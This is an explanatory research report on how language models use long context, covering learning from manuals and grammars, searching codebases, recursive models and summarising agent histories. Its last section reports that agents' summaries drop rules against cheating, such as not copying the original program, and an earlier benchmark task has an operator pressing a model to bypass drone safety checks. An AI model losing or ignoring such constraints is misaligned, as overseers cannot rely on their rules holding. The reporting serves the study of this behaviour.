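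The researchers also repeated the training and the test, leaving out one kind of material each time. The score was 26.3 without the dictionary, 27.3 without sentence pairs, and 33.2 without grammar passages. Even a model trained to use all three benefited little from the grammar. However, each prompt contained only two grammar passages, which the software chose by their textual similarity to the sentence, so many may have explained rules that didn't apply to it.

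### A broader test: CL-bench

Translation is a narrow test of learning from a text. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built a broader one called CL-bench. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, which contain the information needed to solve them. Experts invented some of the material, altered real documents for some, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

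| Category | What the model reads | Example of a task | GPT-5.1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | The laws of a fictional country | Decide a legal case | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | The rules of a new game | Analyse a position | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | A product manual | Find and fix a fault | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Measurements from an experiment | Find the law behind them and use it | 18.1% |

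One context documents the software for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. The model has to turn a human operator's requests into commands, using only documented functions and refusing unsafe requests. The operator asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 by drone D-998 in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a function called "force_launch_override", which doesn't exist. To answer well, the model has to refuse the override and offer a safe sequence of commands that includes the required request for airspace clearance.

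Gemini 3 Pro detected that the function wasn't in the documentation and refused to use it. But its alternative left out the airspace request, the drone's number and the destination. It met two of the four grading criteria shown for the task, so it failed.

A model solves a CL-bench task only if it meets every criterion, and a task has 16.6 criteria on average. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would solve about 17% of such tasks (0.9^16.6), close to the 17.2% average of the ten models in the original test. Real criteria aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a model can score low even when its answers meet most of the criteria. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, and human checks of 100 answers agreed with it more than 90% of the time.

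GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.2% at low reasoning effort to 23.7% at high effort. It ignored relevant information in more than half of its failures and misapplied information in about three fifths, and some failures involved both.

Window size can't explain these failures. The average input was about 10,400 tokens and the longest was 65,000, well within the models' windows. Scores fell as the inputs grew, which fits the evidence on context rot, but the models also failed most tasks with short inputs.

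Among later models, Kimi K2.5 scored 19.2% and MiniMax M3, the only model listed on LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page, scored 20.5%. Neither comes from the three leading laboratories, whose models have improved greatly on other long-text tests since GPT-5.1. The 23.7% score therefore reflects late-2025 models and is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

*CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same two institutions, uses everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and workout logs. In one task, a model must work out the final plan for a book club dinner from a long chat in which the date and venue keep changing. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3% of the 405 tasks. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life* later gave a score of 22.2% for GPT-5.5. Strict grading lowers the scores here too. GPT-5.4 would score about 77% if an answer only had to meet 60% of the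 criteria.

GPT-5.4 solved 23.1% of the tasks with contexts of more than 32,000 tokens, which was better than its average. It misinterpreted the material in 80% of its failures and overlooked something relevant in 36%. In a task about four months of bank statements, for example, it correctly identified convenience stores as the main drain on the user's money but got the monthly totals wrong.

### Studying the text before the questions arrive

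In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models prepare for CL-bench by writing a short set of notes, or "skills", about each of its contexts. The notes then went into the prompt along with the original text.

One copy of the model writes five practice tasks with grading criteria, and another tries to solve them using the text and its current notes. GPT-5.1 grades the answers. Other copies study the failures to revise the notes and use the successes to make the next tasks harder. This cycle runs five times without changing the model's weights.

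The last set of notes isn't always the best, because the practice tasks can become so extreme that the notes no longer suit ordinary questions. The system therefore saves one hard and one easy practice task from each round where it can, and tests every set of notes on them. It keeps the set with the highest value of

(h + 1)/(H + 1) × (e + 1)/(E + 1),

where H and E are the numbers of hard and easy tasks saved, and h and e are the numbers solved. With five of each, notes that solve four hard tasks and one easy task get 0.28. Notes that solve two hard and three easy tasks get 0.33, although the total solved is the same, because the formula favours balance.

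The method raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. Notes written in a single pass raised them only to 22.1% and 12.3%. The original text already contained all the necessary information, so the improvement must come from the extra work of organising and practising. GPT-4.1 scored 16.1% with GPT-5.1's notes, almost as high as with its own, so a strong model could write notes on a manual once for a cheaper model to use.

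### Moving a text out of the window

Even good notes take up room in the context window, and the model still has to process the original text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the stored keys and values of a 100,000-token grammar extract take up about 13 gigabytes. A developer can instead use training to convert the text into a more compact form. *Cartridges* replaces the text with a small trained add-on, while *SIEVE* (2026) aims to put what the model can learn from the text into its weights.

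Both use Kalamang as a test. *SIEVE* starts from an extract of about 50,000 tokens and divides it into groups of word translations, individual grammar rules and example sentences. For comparison, it gives a model the material in the prompt. The model's context window was extended by rescaling the position encoding, which may make prompting look weaker than it is.

Aycock and colleagues tested a simpler way of putting Kalamang into the weights. They fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 1,200 sentence pairs from the grammar. The training took an hour on one processor. NLLB scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini 1.5 Flash with the whole book in its prompt (34.4). It did worse than Gemini when translating into English, scoring 28.6 against 34.4. But when the researchers fine-tuned Gemini on the same sentences, it scored 6 to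 12 points lower than when it had them in its prompt.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to use new material. Šnajdr and colleagues trained a second copy of their Qwen3 model to reproduce correct translations, instead of rewarding it for good ones. The training data included four varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, and on these the copy scored 60, against 52 for the rewarded model. On five languages outside the training data, it averaged 9, compared with 27 for the rewarded model and 18 for the model before either kind of training. Learning Romansh had made it worse at using a dictionary to translate languages such as Dinka and Wolof.

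### Can long context replace learning in the weights?

People learning a job remember what they learn and build on it. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can do the same by keeping its experience in its context, or whether it needs continual learning, which means repeatedly updating its weights as it gains experience.

Dou and colleagues favour learning from context because they consider fine-tuning and continual learning expensive and liable to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it acquires new ones. A model that learns well from its context could specialise at once, with no change to its weights. The Qwen3 copy that learned to reproduce translations supports their concern, because it did worse on unfamiliar languages than before its training. But the models of early 2026 were still far from learning this well on their benchmark, and Dou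 and colleagues present context learning as promising but unsolved.

Aycock and colleagues favour training for translation. A small model trained on Kalamang can translate a thousand sentences without a grammar in its context, and it costs little to run. As with sorting complaints, training suits a stable, repetitive task better than one whose rules keep changing.

Šnajdr and colleagues propose using training to improve a model's general skill at learning from context, while leaving the facts about each language in the prompt. Their results on unfamiliar languages support this approach, but the models had only three or four billion parameters and the prompts were far shorter than a book.

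Capacity is a problem for anyone relying on context alone. An employee who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day would fill a million-token window in 25 working days. After that, the software would have to summarise or search the record, and might lose something important. A window ten times as long would last about a year, but the model would still have to find and correctly apply what it had read.

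The disagreement also depends on how much of what people learn they can put into words. A manual can state a safety procedure, but it is harder to write down what makes a sentence sound natural. In the Kanuri study, native speakers compared GPT-4.1's translations with those of other native speakers, on a scale where 100% meant the two were equally good. The model scored 21% to 35% for conveying the meaning but only 7% to 15% for fluency. The linguist, who had also learned from books, did no better, scoring 27% and 12%. A longer context window won't close this gap if the books don't contain the missing knowledge. Thousands of real conversations might close it, whether they are in the model's prompt or its training data.

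## What changes when a whole codebase or a body of literature fits in the context window?

A context window of a million tokens can hold a small software project or roughly 90 research papers. With all that text in the prompt, a model no longer depends on a search program to pick the right passages, and it often does better than when given only selected passages. But an agent, a model that uses tools in a loop and reads the results, can search a collection and open only the files it needs. This works at least as well on many tasks, and the collection can be far larger than the window.

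### What fits in a million tokens

Mirendil equates ten million tokens, the window of its Fern model, with about 500,000 lines of code, or 20 tokens per line. At that rate, a million tokens hold 50,000 lines, while Google's figure is 30,000, or about 33 tokens per line. Willison (2024) quotes an estimate from the startup Magic AI that 100 million tokens hold about ten million lines, or about 10 tokens per line. A line of code can be a single bracket or a long comment, so a developer has to count a project's tokens to know whether it fits.

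Epoch AI puts gotree, a biology toolkit, at about 16,000 lines of code. At 20 tokens per line, that takes 320,000 tokens and fits easily in the context window. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, is too large to fit. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 861,000 lines, which would take 17 million tokens at the same rate.

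*Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 98% of the code repositories on GitHub fit in two million tokens. But widely used projects tend to be large. The paper's test draws on 12 well-known Python projects. Five of them were too big for a two-million-token window, and those five supplied 394 of the 500 problems.

At three quarters of a word per token, a research paper of 8,000 words takes about 10,700 tokens, so a million-token window holds about 94 such papers, or somewhat fewer once tables and figures are included. Papers on the 60 trials in a medical review would fit, as would most of the research on translating Kalamang with language models. But PubMed, the US index of biomedical research, has tens of millions of entries, and their abstracts alone would take billions of tokens.

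### Fixing bugs with the code in the prompt

Someone with a large collection can put all of it in the prompt, retrieve passages, or let an agent search and open files. A fair comparison of these methods uses the same model for all three.

Jiang and colleagues put code directly into the prompt to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that users reported in open-source software. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. The researchers removed comments, test files and other material not needed to run the program. If the code was still too long, the model ranked the files by name and folder, and the software filled the prompt from the top of the list. The prompt included the needed files in 98.8% of cases. The model then restated the relevant code, reasoned about the problem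 and wrote a change. It made eight attempts, and the software used tests and a majority vote to choose one.

They compared this with two scaffolds, programs that give a model tools and set the order of its work. Agentless follows fixed steps to locate the faulty code, repair it and check the repair. CodeAct lets the model explore and edit files freely for up to 60 rounds.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average cost per problem |
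|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the prompt | 38.0% | 50.8% | $2.60 |
| Agentless | 32.0% | 47.8% | $0.25 |
| CodeAct | 18.8% | 46.4% | $0.87 |

Putting the code in the prompt gave the best results with both Gemini models, at three to ten times the cost. Part of its lead comes from comparing it with scaffolds that didn't suit the models. Agentless solved only 11% with Gemini 1.5 Pro until the researchers adapted it, because its developers had designed it for other models. The lead over CodeAct also shrank from 19 points with the older Gemini to 4 with the newer one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CodeAct solved 58.0%, more than any method in the table.

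A long prompt did help with finding the faulty code. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the code and named the six most relevant files. It missed a needed file in 75 of the 500 problems, while the search steps in Agentless missed one in 88. Jiang and colleagues then gave the selected files to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 48.6% of the problems. Agentless with the same Claude model solved 45.2%.

*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, seems to contradict these results. It tested OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano on 100 problems from the same set. The model solved 31 when it worked as an agent, but none when it had to answer in one step from a 64,000-token prompt that included every file it needed. The agent's whole record of work on a problem typically stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so it succeeded without using a long context.

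The score of zero probably exaggerates the difficulty of reading 64,000 tokens. The model had to write its change in a format that specifies exact line numbers, and many of its answers had the wrong numbers or named files that didn't exist. Sam-Bodden (2026) reports in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* that seven of nine changes a model wrote in this kind of format couldn't be applied. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model quote the old code and write its replacement. An agent, unlike a model that answers in one step, can also notice a rejected change and try again.

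Sam-Bodden's main experiment tested how much of the code a model needs once someone has found the place to edit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 70 problems from SWE-bench Verified that required changes to at least two files. With the whole files in the prompt, an average of 25,400 tokens, it solved 19. With only the parts that needed editing, an average of 6,900 tokens, it solved 25. The difference could be due to chance, since an identical rerun with the short prompts solved 23. The short prompts also showed where the fault was, but the surrounding code evidently added little.

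A codebase too long for the context window can't simply be replaced by short summaries of its parts. Sam-Bodden asked a model 45 questions about how pieces of software behave, and it answered 27 correctly from the code but only 4 from summaries of up to 180 tokens. Summaries written by a leading model were no more useful than those written by a model with three billion parameters.

### Why coding tools search files

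Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all explore a project by searching and opening files, even though they run models that accept a million tokens. Many important projects don't fit in a window that size, so a tool that has to handle them needs a way to search.

Code also suits exact search. If a developer wants to change what the function "parse_date" returns, a text search lists every line that contains the name, in every file. *Better Call Grep* (2026) tested this on code completion and found that it locates the definitions of functions and variables more accurately than searching by similarity of meaning, and takes less than 0.02 seconds. The search also runs on the current files, whereas a copy of the project in the prompt becomes outdated as soon as the agent edits something. Replacing the edited file in the prompt invalidates the cache for everything after it.

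Costs add up because the model processes its whole context at every step. At the November 2026 prices for Claude Fable 5.2, the input for 40 steps with a full million-token window would cost about $18, even if every step after the first used the cache. With 50,000 tokens in the window, it would cost about 90 cents. Long prompts may also cost more per token, as Willison noted in March 2026 about Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000 tokens.

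Searching a codebase also uses many tokens. In *CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent processed an average of 631,000 tokens over 23 rounds for each problem it solved, mostly while looking for the file to change. Adding a separate model trained to find candidate files cut the tokens per solved problem by 19% and raised the number of solved problems from 129 to 135 out of 500. A less accurate search program, whose suggestions were right 37.5% of the time, made the agent perform worse. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), which tested models on classification tasks, agents used far more tokens than single prompts but never overflowed the context window, while some single prompts did.

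Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues challenge the preference for file search. They asked 720 questions about 15 Python projects, such as where a program uses a certain setting, and tested four models with two kinds of agent. One agent could open files and search an index, which stores each passage with a list of numbers representing its meaning so that the software can find passages similar to the question. The other agent passed the search to a second copy of the model, which explored the files with text search and sent back a short report. The agent with the index answered 65.2% of the questions correctly. The agent that passed on the search answered 46.2% correctly and cost more than twice as much per correct answer.

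The hand-off between the two copies may explain much of the gap. It caused 41.8% of the second agent's failures, often because the report omitted something and the main copy gave a confident wrong answer. Without those failures, the second agent's failure rate would fall from 34.4% to about 20%, close to the 21.9% of the agent with the index. The gap is therefore weaker evidence against an agent that searches files itself. The index's advantage was also smaller for larger projects, though it remained for SymPy, the largest. Neither agent had the whole project in its prompt, so the comparison doesn't include a full-context method.

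To edit code rather than just answer questions about it, an agent needs the exact text. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) found that retrieving passages often misses the files that need editing. Shortening the code by deleting individual tokens keeps those files but changes the text that an edit must quote, and in one case the model rewrote a line that didn't exist. Selecting a few files and showing them in full avoids both problems. A larger window fits more files, so the selection doesn't have to be as accurate.

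### Long documents: one model, four methods

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison beyond code in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*. They used GPT-5 throughout, on 200 questions from each test. For passage retrieval, the software supplied the ten best matches. A search agent could search repeatedly and request documents. Codex received the text in ordinary files, without a special search program, and could search or process them by writing small programs.

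| Test | Length (tokens) | Text in the prompt | Passage retrieval | Search agent | Codex with files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 188,000 | 61.0 | 50.5 | 59.0 | 61.5 |
| Oolong-Real | 385,000 | 22.5 | 13.4 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| Oolong-Synthetic | 536,000 | 59.2 | 45.5 | 31.4 | 71.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 750 million | 20.0 | 65.0 | 72.5 | 88.5 |

LongBench v2 gives the fairest comparison of full context with the other methods, because many of its texts fit in GPT-5's window. Putting the text in the prompt scored 10.5 points higher than retrieval and about the same as Codex on this benchmark. GPT-5 read texts above 200,000 tokens in overlapping pieces and combined its answers, so the two Oolong rows don't show what a model could do with the whole text in its window. The prompt for BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of 100,000 web documents, held only a random sample. Current leading models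 have longer windows and use them better, so they might well close the gap on the Oolong tests.

The Oolong tests require counting and combining information across a whole text. In one example, Codex had to find the last spell that a character casts in each episode of a fantasy game. It wrote a program that split the transcript into episodes and searched each one for spells, then corrected the program when the output showed that it had missed many of them. A program can count as reliably over 300,000 tokens as over a short text, but it can be crude when the task depends on meaning. In another example, Codex had to identify contradictions among 1,772 pairs of sentences, and its program looked for words such as "no" and "never".

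Adding a retrieval program to Codex lowered its score on BrowseComp-Plus from 88.5 to 84.0 or 78.5, depending on the program. With the added program, Codex searched less on its own, and Cao and colleagues suspect that it relied too much on an imperfect ranking.

### Finding, combining and noticing gaps in a literature

Some questions about a body of literature need only one fact, such as a paper's sample size, but others, such as whether larger studies find smaller effects, require comparing facts from every paper. About 65% of the 4,978 questions about research literature in *LitTraceQA* (2026) need evidence from at least two papers. Only 43.5% of the evidence is in ordinary text. The rest is in tables, figures, equations and citations between papers, so a search that covers only the prose would miss much of the evidence.

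*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder it is to combine information from documents than to find it. The study tested ten methods for working with collections of documents, all using one small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. One of its tests, Loong, uses academic papers, financial reports and legal cases, and groups questions by the kind of reasoning they need. The table shows three of the methods. RAPTOR retrieves from summaries it makes before it receives the question, CodeAgent explores the documents by writing programs, and R3Con is the researchers' own system.

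| Method | Locating a fact | Comparing facts | Following a chain | Grouping documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 51.3% | 16.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| CodeAgent | 63.5% | 45.3% | 22.8% | 12.9% |
| R3Con | 66.0% | 50.0% | 33.7% | 23.3% |

All three methods could often locate a fact, but retrieval almost completely failed when the model had to connect facts or sort the documents into groups. On the academic papers, RAPTOR and three other retrieval methods scored below 1%, while CodeAgent scored 13.8% and R3Con 27.6%. Even R3Con, the best method, got most questions about the papers wrong, at least with this model.

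R3Con summarizes each document in light of the question, then rereads each one alongside the summaries of the others. Next it designs a table or another structure for the facts, fills it in from the original documents, and has an agent work out the answer. The preparation with summaries mattered most, and without it the score on Loong fell from 37.4% to 24.0%.

*Dracula* illustrates why a second reading helps when the task is to list everyone Dracula kills. Bram Stoker's novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper articles. A ship's captain writes in his log that he will tie his hands to the wheel, and a newspaper later reports an unidentified body lashed to the helm. The log entry identifies the body as the captain's, but it looks like a minor detail until the reader has seen the newspaper report. One system dropped the detail when it summarised the log. Another lost the deaths of the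 crew before it reached the evidence that Dracula was on board. Only R3Con named all 13 victims.

But the novel has about 160,000 words, or 213,000 tokens, and would fit in the window of any leading model. Theologitis and colleagues didn't test a model with the whole book, or all the academic papers, in its prompt. A scientist with 90 papers and a million-token window would need that comparison.

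They did test a leading model as an agent on *CorpusQA*, a benchmark from Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) with collections of up to ten million tokens and questions that require calculations across hundreds of documents. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 scored 70% by searching the files, while R3Con scored 71% with the small Qwen model at about a quarter of the cost. A capable agent can therefore do much of this work without special preparation, and a good method can make up for a much weaker model.

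Noticing what is missing is a different task, and none of these comparisons measures it directly. Suppose that 60 trials of a drug all exclude patients over 75. If no passage mentions the lack of evidence on older patients, a search won't find the gap unless someone already suspects it. A model with all 60 trials in its window could notice it, but so could an agent that records each trial's age range in a table.

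Contradictions are harder to find because the number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of claims. If 90 papers make 20 claims each, there are 1,800 claims and about 1.6 million pairs. A researcher can narrow these down by sorting the claims by subject, but may then miss contradictions between papers that use different terms for the same thing.

### Recursive language models

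A recursive language model handles a long text by treating it as data for a program. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the text as a variable in a Python environment, outside the model's context window. At first, the model sees only basic information, such as the text's length and opening. It then writes code to inspect and divide the text, and the code can call the model again on any piece.

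For example, a company might want to know how many of its 10,000 customer letters are complaints about late delivery, month by month. The model writes a program that separates the letters, sends each to a fresh copy of the model with the question "Is this about late delivery?", saves the answers and counts them by month. The main model receives only a short extract of what the program prints, so its window doesn't fill up. The copies answer directly at a recursion depth of 1, but at greater depths they can divide their own piece and call further copies.

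The table shows results for GPT-5, which used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the extra calls. CodeQA contains questions about code repositories, and this version of BrowseComp-Plus has 1,000 documents. In Oolong, the model must classify every entry in a list and combine the results. In Oolong-Pairs, it must return all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

| Method | CodeQA (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | Oolong (131,000) | Oolong-Pairs (32,000) |
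|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5's window took at most 272,000 tokens of input, so the low scores in the first two columns are partly due to the length of the texts. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, got around that limit just as well by keeping the text in a file. Recursion made the biggest difference on Oolong-Pairs, where GPT-5 failed almost completely even though the text filled only an eighth of its window. Some of that failure may come from having to write out a very long list of pairs, which a program can assemble piece by piece. The test also has only 20 questions.

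The method doesn't help everywhere. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, it scored 54.0 on LongBench v2, seven points below GPT-5 with the text in its prompt. Theologitis and colleagues found that it did no better than CodeAgent on Loong. The model also has to be good at programming. For the open model Qwen3-Coder, increasing the depth from 1 to 2 lowered the Oolong score from 48.0 to 26.0, because errors in its code spread to the extra calls.

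Subquadratic objects that looping over a text adds cost and delay and may still miss something important. Zhang and colleagues' figures only partly support this. On Oolong, the recursive model cost an average of 43 cents per question, compared with 14 cents for a single prompt. On BrowseComp-Plus, it cost an average of 99 cents, while reading all the documents would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 even with GPT-5-mini. Some runs were far more expensive than average, with the model making call after call without finding an answer.

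### Which tasks need everything in view at once

Zhang and colleagues classify tasks by how the work grows with the length of the text. Finding one fact takes about the same amount of reasoning in a long text as in a short one. Counting the complaints in a set of letters takes twice as much when there are twice as many letters, but each letter can be read separately. Neither task needs a long window if a program can divide the text.

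Comparing every part with every other is more demanding. Suppose a collection of a million tokens consists of ten parts of 100,000 tokens each. A model with a window slightly above 200,000 tokens needs 45 prompts, and nine million tokens of reading, to see every pair of parts together. If an answer depends on three places, covering every combination of three parts takes 120 prompts of 300,000 tokens each, or 36 million tokens. A million-token window needs only one prompt in either case. Fitting everything in the window therefore saves the most reading when a task connects several distant passages and nobody can tell in advance which ones, as with the captain in *Dracula*. Even then, a model with a smaller window could take notes and reread, and a model with everything in its window may still miss the connection.

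Finding flaws in software is dual-use, because a maintainer can use the result to repair a program and an attacker can use it to break in. An agent can look for flaws within a single function by going through a project one file at a time, so a longer window adds little there. Other flaws arise between parts of a program, for example when one part assumes that another has already checked some input. A longer window makes the model more likely to see both parts together, which should help it find these flaws.

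Studies of bug fixing give little evidence of how large this advantage is. In SWE-bench, a user has already noticed and described the problem, which gives the model something to search for. Finding an unknown flaw is more like noticing a gap in a literature, because there is no such description to start from. To measure the advantage, an experiment would have to give the same model the same program, once in full and once through file search, and compare how many flaws it finds each time.

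A short context window does little to prevent misuse. File search lets a model work on a project many times larger than its window, and anyone can write the software for a recursive language model. Tests of a model's ability to find flaws should include these methods, because a model that fails when given the code in a single prompt may succeed as an agent.

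## Do longer context windows let AI agents complete longer tasks?

A longer context window lets an agent work for longer before it has to discard part of its record of the task. But an agent that summarises its work and continues from the summary can complete many of the same tasks in a much shorter window. Some models do just as well this way, while others, mostly small or older ones, do clearly worse. Since 2024, the tasks that agents can complete have kept getting longer while the context windows of leading models have hardly grown, so better models probably account for most of the progress in that period.

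### How an agent fills its window

At each step, an agent's scaffold adds the model's latest action, such as a command to run a test, and the result to the prompt. The full record of reasoning, actions and results is called the agent's trajectory, and the model processes all of it again at the next step.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each step adds 3,000 tokens. The full trajectory contains 600,000 tokens, which fits in a window of a million but overflows a window of 200,000 at step 67. By the end, the model has processed about 60 million tokens, because it rereads all the earlier steps at each new step. At the November 2026 prices for Claude Fable 5.2, the rereading costs about $12 even if all of it comes from the cache.

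Many real trajectories are shorter than 200,000 tokens. The successful runs collected for *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averaged 8,800 tokens for fixing software bugs, 35,300 for searching the web and 122,800 for office work with files. By contrast, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used tasks on which a run typically produces several hundred thousand tokens.

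The context length a task requires also depends on how the model approaches it, so a window that is too short for one model may be long enough for another. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the median tool result was 26 characters long for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 918 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini also took about half as many steps as the other models.

### What an agent can do when the window is full

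When the context window fills up, the simplest response is to stop, but that wastes the work if the job is unfinished. The scaffold can instead drop the oldest messages, or replace old tool results with a placeholder. Clearing a result does little harm if the agent can run the same command again. According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic reported that clearing old tool results alone improved performance on an internal search test by 29%.

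The scaffold can also have the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (VG and PS, 2026) compares these options on a customer service test with a budget of 10,000 tokens. The agent completed 45% of the tasks when the history grew until it overflowed, 75% when the software dropped old messages, and 85% to 94% with compaction. VG and PS work for the company that makes the compaction software, and they tested each method on only 18 to 20 tasks, so the exact differences mean little.

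An agent that can write files can also save its plan, findings and failed attempts, then open the notes when it needs them. The disk holds far more than any context window, but the agent has to keep track of which notes exist and identify when one is relevant.

Finally, an agent can hand parts of the job to other agents, each with its own empty context window. If ten sub-agents each take 20 steps of 3,000 tokens and return a 1,000-token report, the main agent's trajectory grows by about 10,000 tokens instead of 600,000. The reports can leave out something important, as happened in the code-search comparison in the previous section. The job also has to divide into fairly independent parts.

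### Compaction, step by step

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe a typical procedure for an agent with a window of 80,000 tokens:

1. After each step, the scaffold checks how much room remains. It starts compaction when fewer than 10,240 tokens are left, so at a length of about 70,000.
2. It adds an instruction asking the model to summarise the goal, the completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors and plausible next steps.
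3. The model writes the summary with the whole trajectory still in its window.
4. The scaffold builds a new prompt from its standing instructions, the summary and the last two steps in full. It discards everything else.
5. The agent continues. At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary along with the newer steps.

In the 200-step example, a scaffold that compacts its context to a 5,000-token summary at 190,000 tokens would do so three times, after steps 64, 126 and 188. The model would process about 19 million tokens instead of 60 million, so compaction can save money even when the whole job would fit in the window.

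Summarizing also takes time, and the model has to guess what it will need later. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, found that writing summaries took up 26% to 44% of the running time in tests with two open models. They also traced the failures that followed. In one search task, the agent had three candidates and had partly verified the right one, Tom. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom. In a coding task, the user wanted to remove a function from one file and keep it in another. The summary recorded this as an instruction to remove it everywhere, and the agent broke the program. About 90% of the failures came from omissions like the missing candidate.

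Slipstream lets the agent continue with its full context while a second process writes the summary. Another model then checks the summary against the steps the agent has just taken, and has it corrected if it lacks something those steps relied on. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points and cut running time by up to 39.7%. The check works because at least 88% of errors first affected the agent's behaviour within three steps.

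### Compaction on jobs that last for hours

Most scaffolds compact the context when the window is 90% to 95% full. Salle and colleagues tested whether the timing and method of compaction matter for leading models. They ran every model in the open-source scaffold OpenCode so that differences between scaffolds could not affect the results.

The researchers used three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent writes code to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one processor to train a small language model for a particular test. The researchers set the scaffold to compact the context when it reached a given length, which they varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and ran each task twice at each setting. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it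 rarely filled enough of its window to need compaction.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Compactions per run, at 160,000 tokens | Compactions per run, at 380,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,050,000 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 | 27.7 | 0.8 |

Changing when compaction began made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did as well with an effective window of 160,000 tokens, which led to 15 summaries per run, as it did with a larger window and two summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on PaperBench when compaction began early, scoring 0.38 out of 1 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above, where it matched the other models. Its ProgramBench score stayed level, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

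GPT-5.3-Codex has the smallest context window of the three, but that can't directly explain its lower score, because all the models compacted at the same lengths. It is also the oldest, and Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that developers of million-token models may have trained them more on continuing from a summary. GPT-5.3-Codex got worse from about the eighth compaction onward, whereas GPT-5.4 showed no decline after 16.

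These settings cover only 16% to 38% of a million-token window. But at the highest setting, the models compacted their context at most twice per run on average, so a longer limit would have prevented few compactions. The small number of tasks is a more serious weakness. The PaperBench scores come from three papers and the ProgramBench scores from two programs, so the experiment could easily miss a difference of a few points.

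Salle and colleagues also compared five ways of compacting at the 160,000-token setting. In the default, the agent's own model wrote a summary. The other four each made one change to this: clearing old tool results, saving a full copy of the context to a file, deleting older reasoning before the summary, or having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary.

None of the alternatives beat the default. The saved copy helped no model, even though the agent could use it to look up anything the summary left out, and it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score from 0.38 to about 0.24. Deleting old reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did using Haiku's summaries. Neither change clearly affected Claude Opus 4.6, so a developer can't assume that a method that works for one model will work for another.

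### Rules that disappear from the summary

A good score does not show that all the instructions are still in the agent's context window. The ProgramBench prompt contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. In OpenCode, the summary replaces the user's first message, so a rule stays in the window only if the model includes it in the summary. OpenCode explicitly instructs the model to include constraints that should persist.

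The first summary in a run still left out an average of 0.92 rules out of three. The tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries have no source to restore it from. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never left out all three. GPT-5.4 left out 1.76. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, and 80% of its summaries omitted all three. The mix of models may also explain part of the rise over a run, because Claude Opus 4.6 compacted less often and so contributed fewer of the late summaries.

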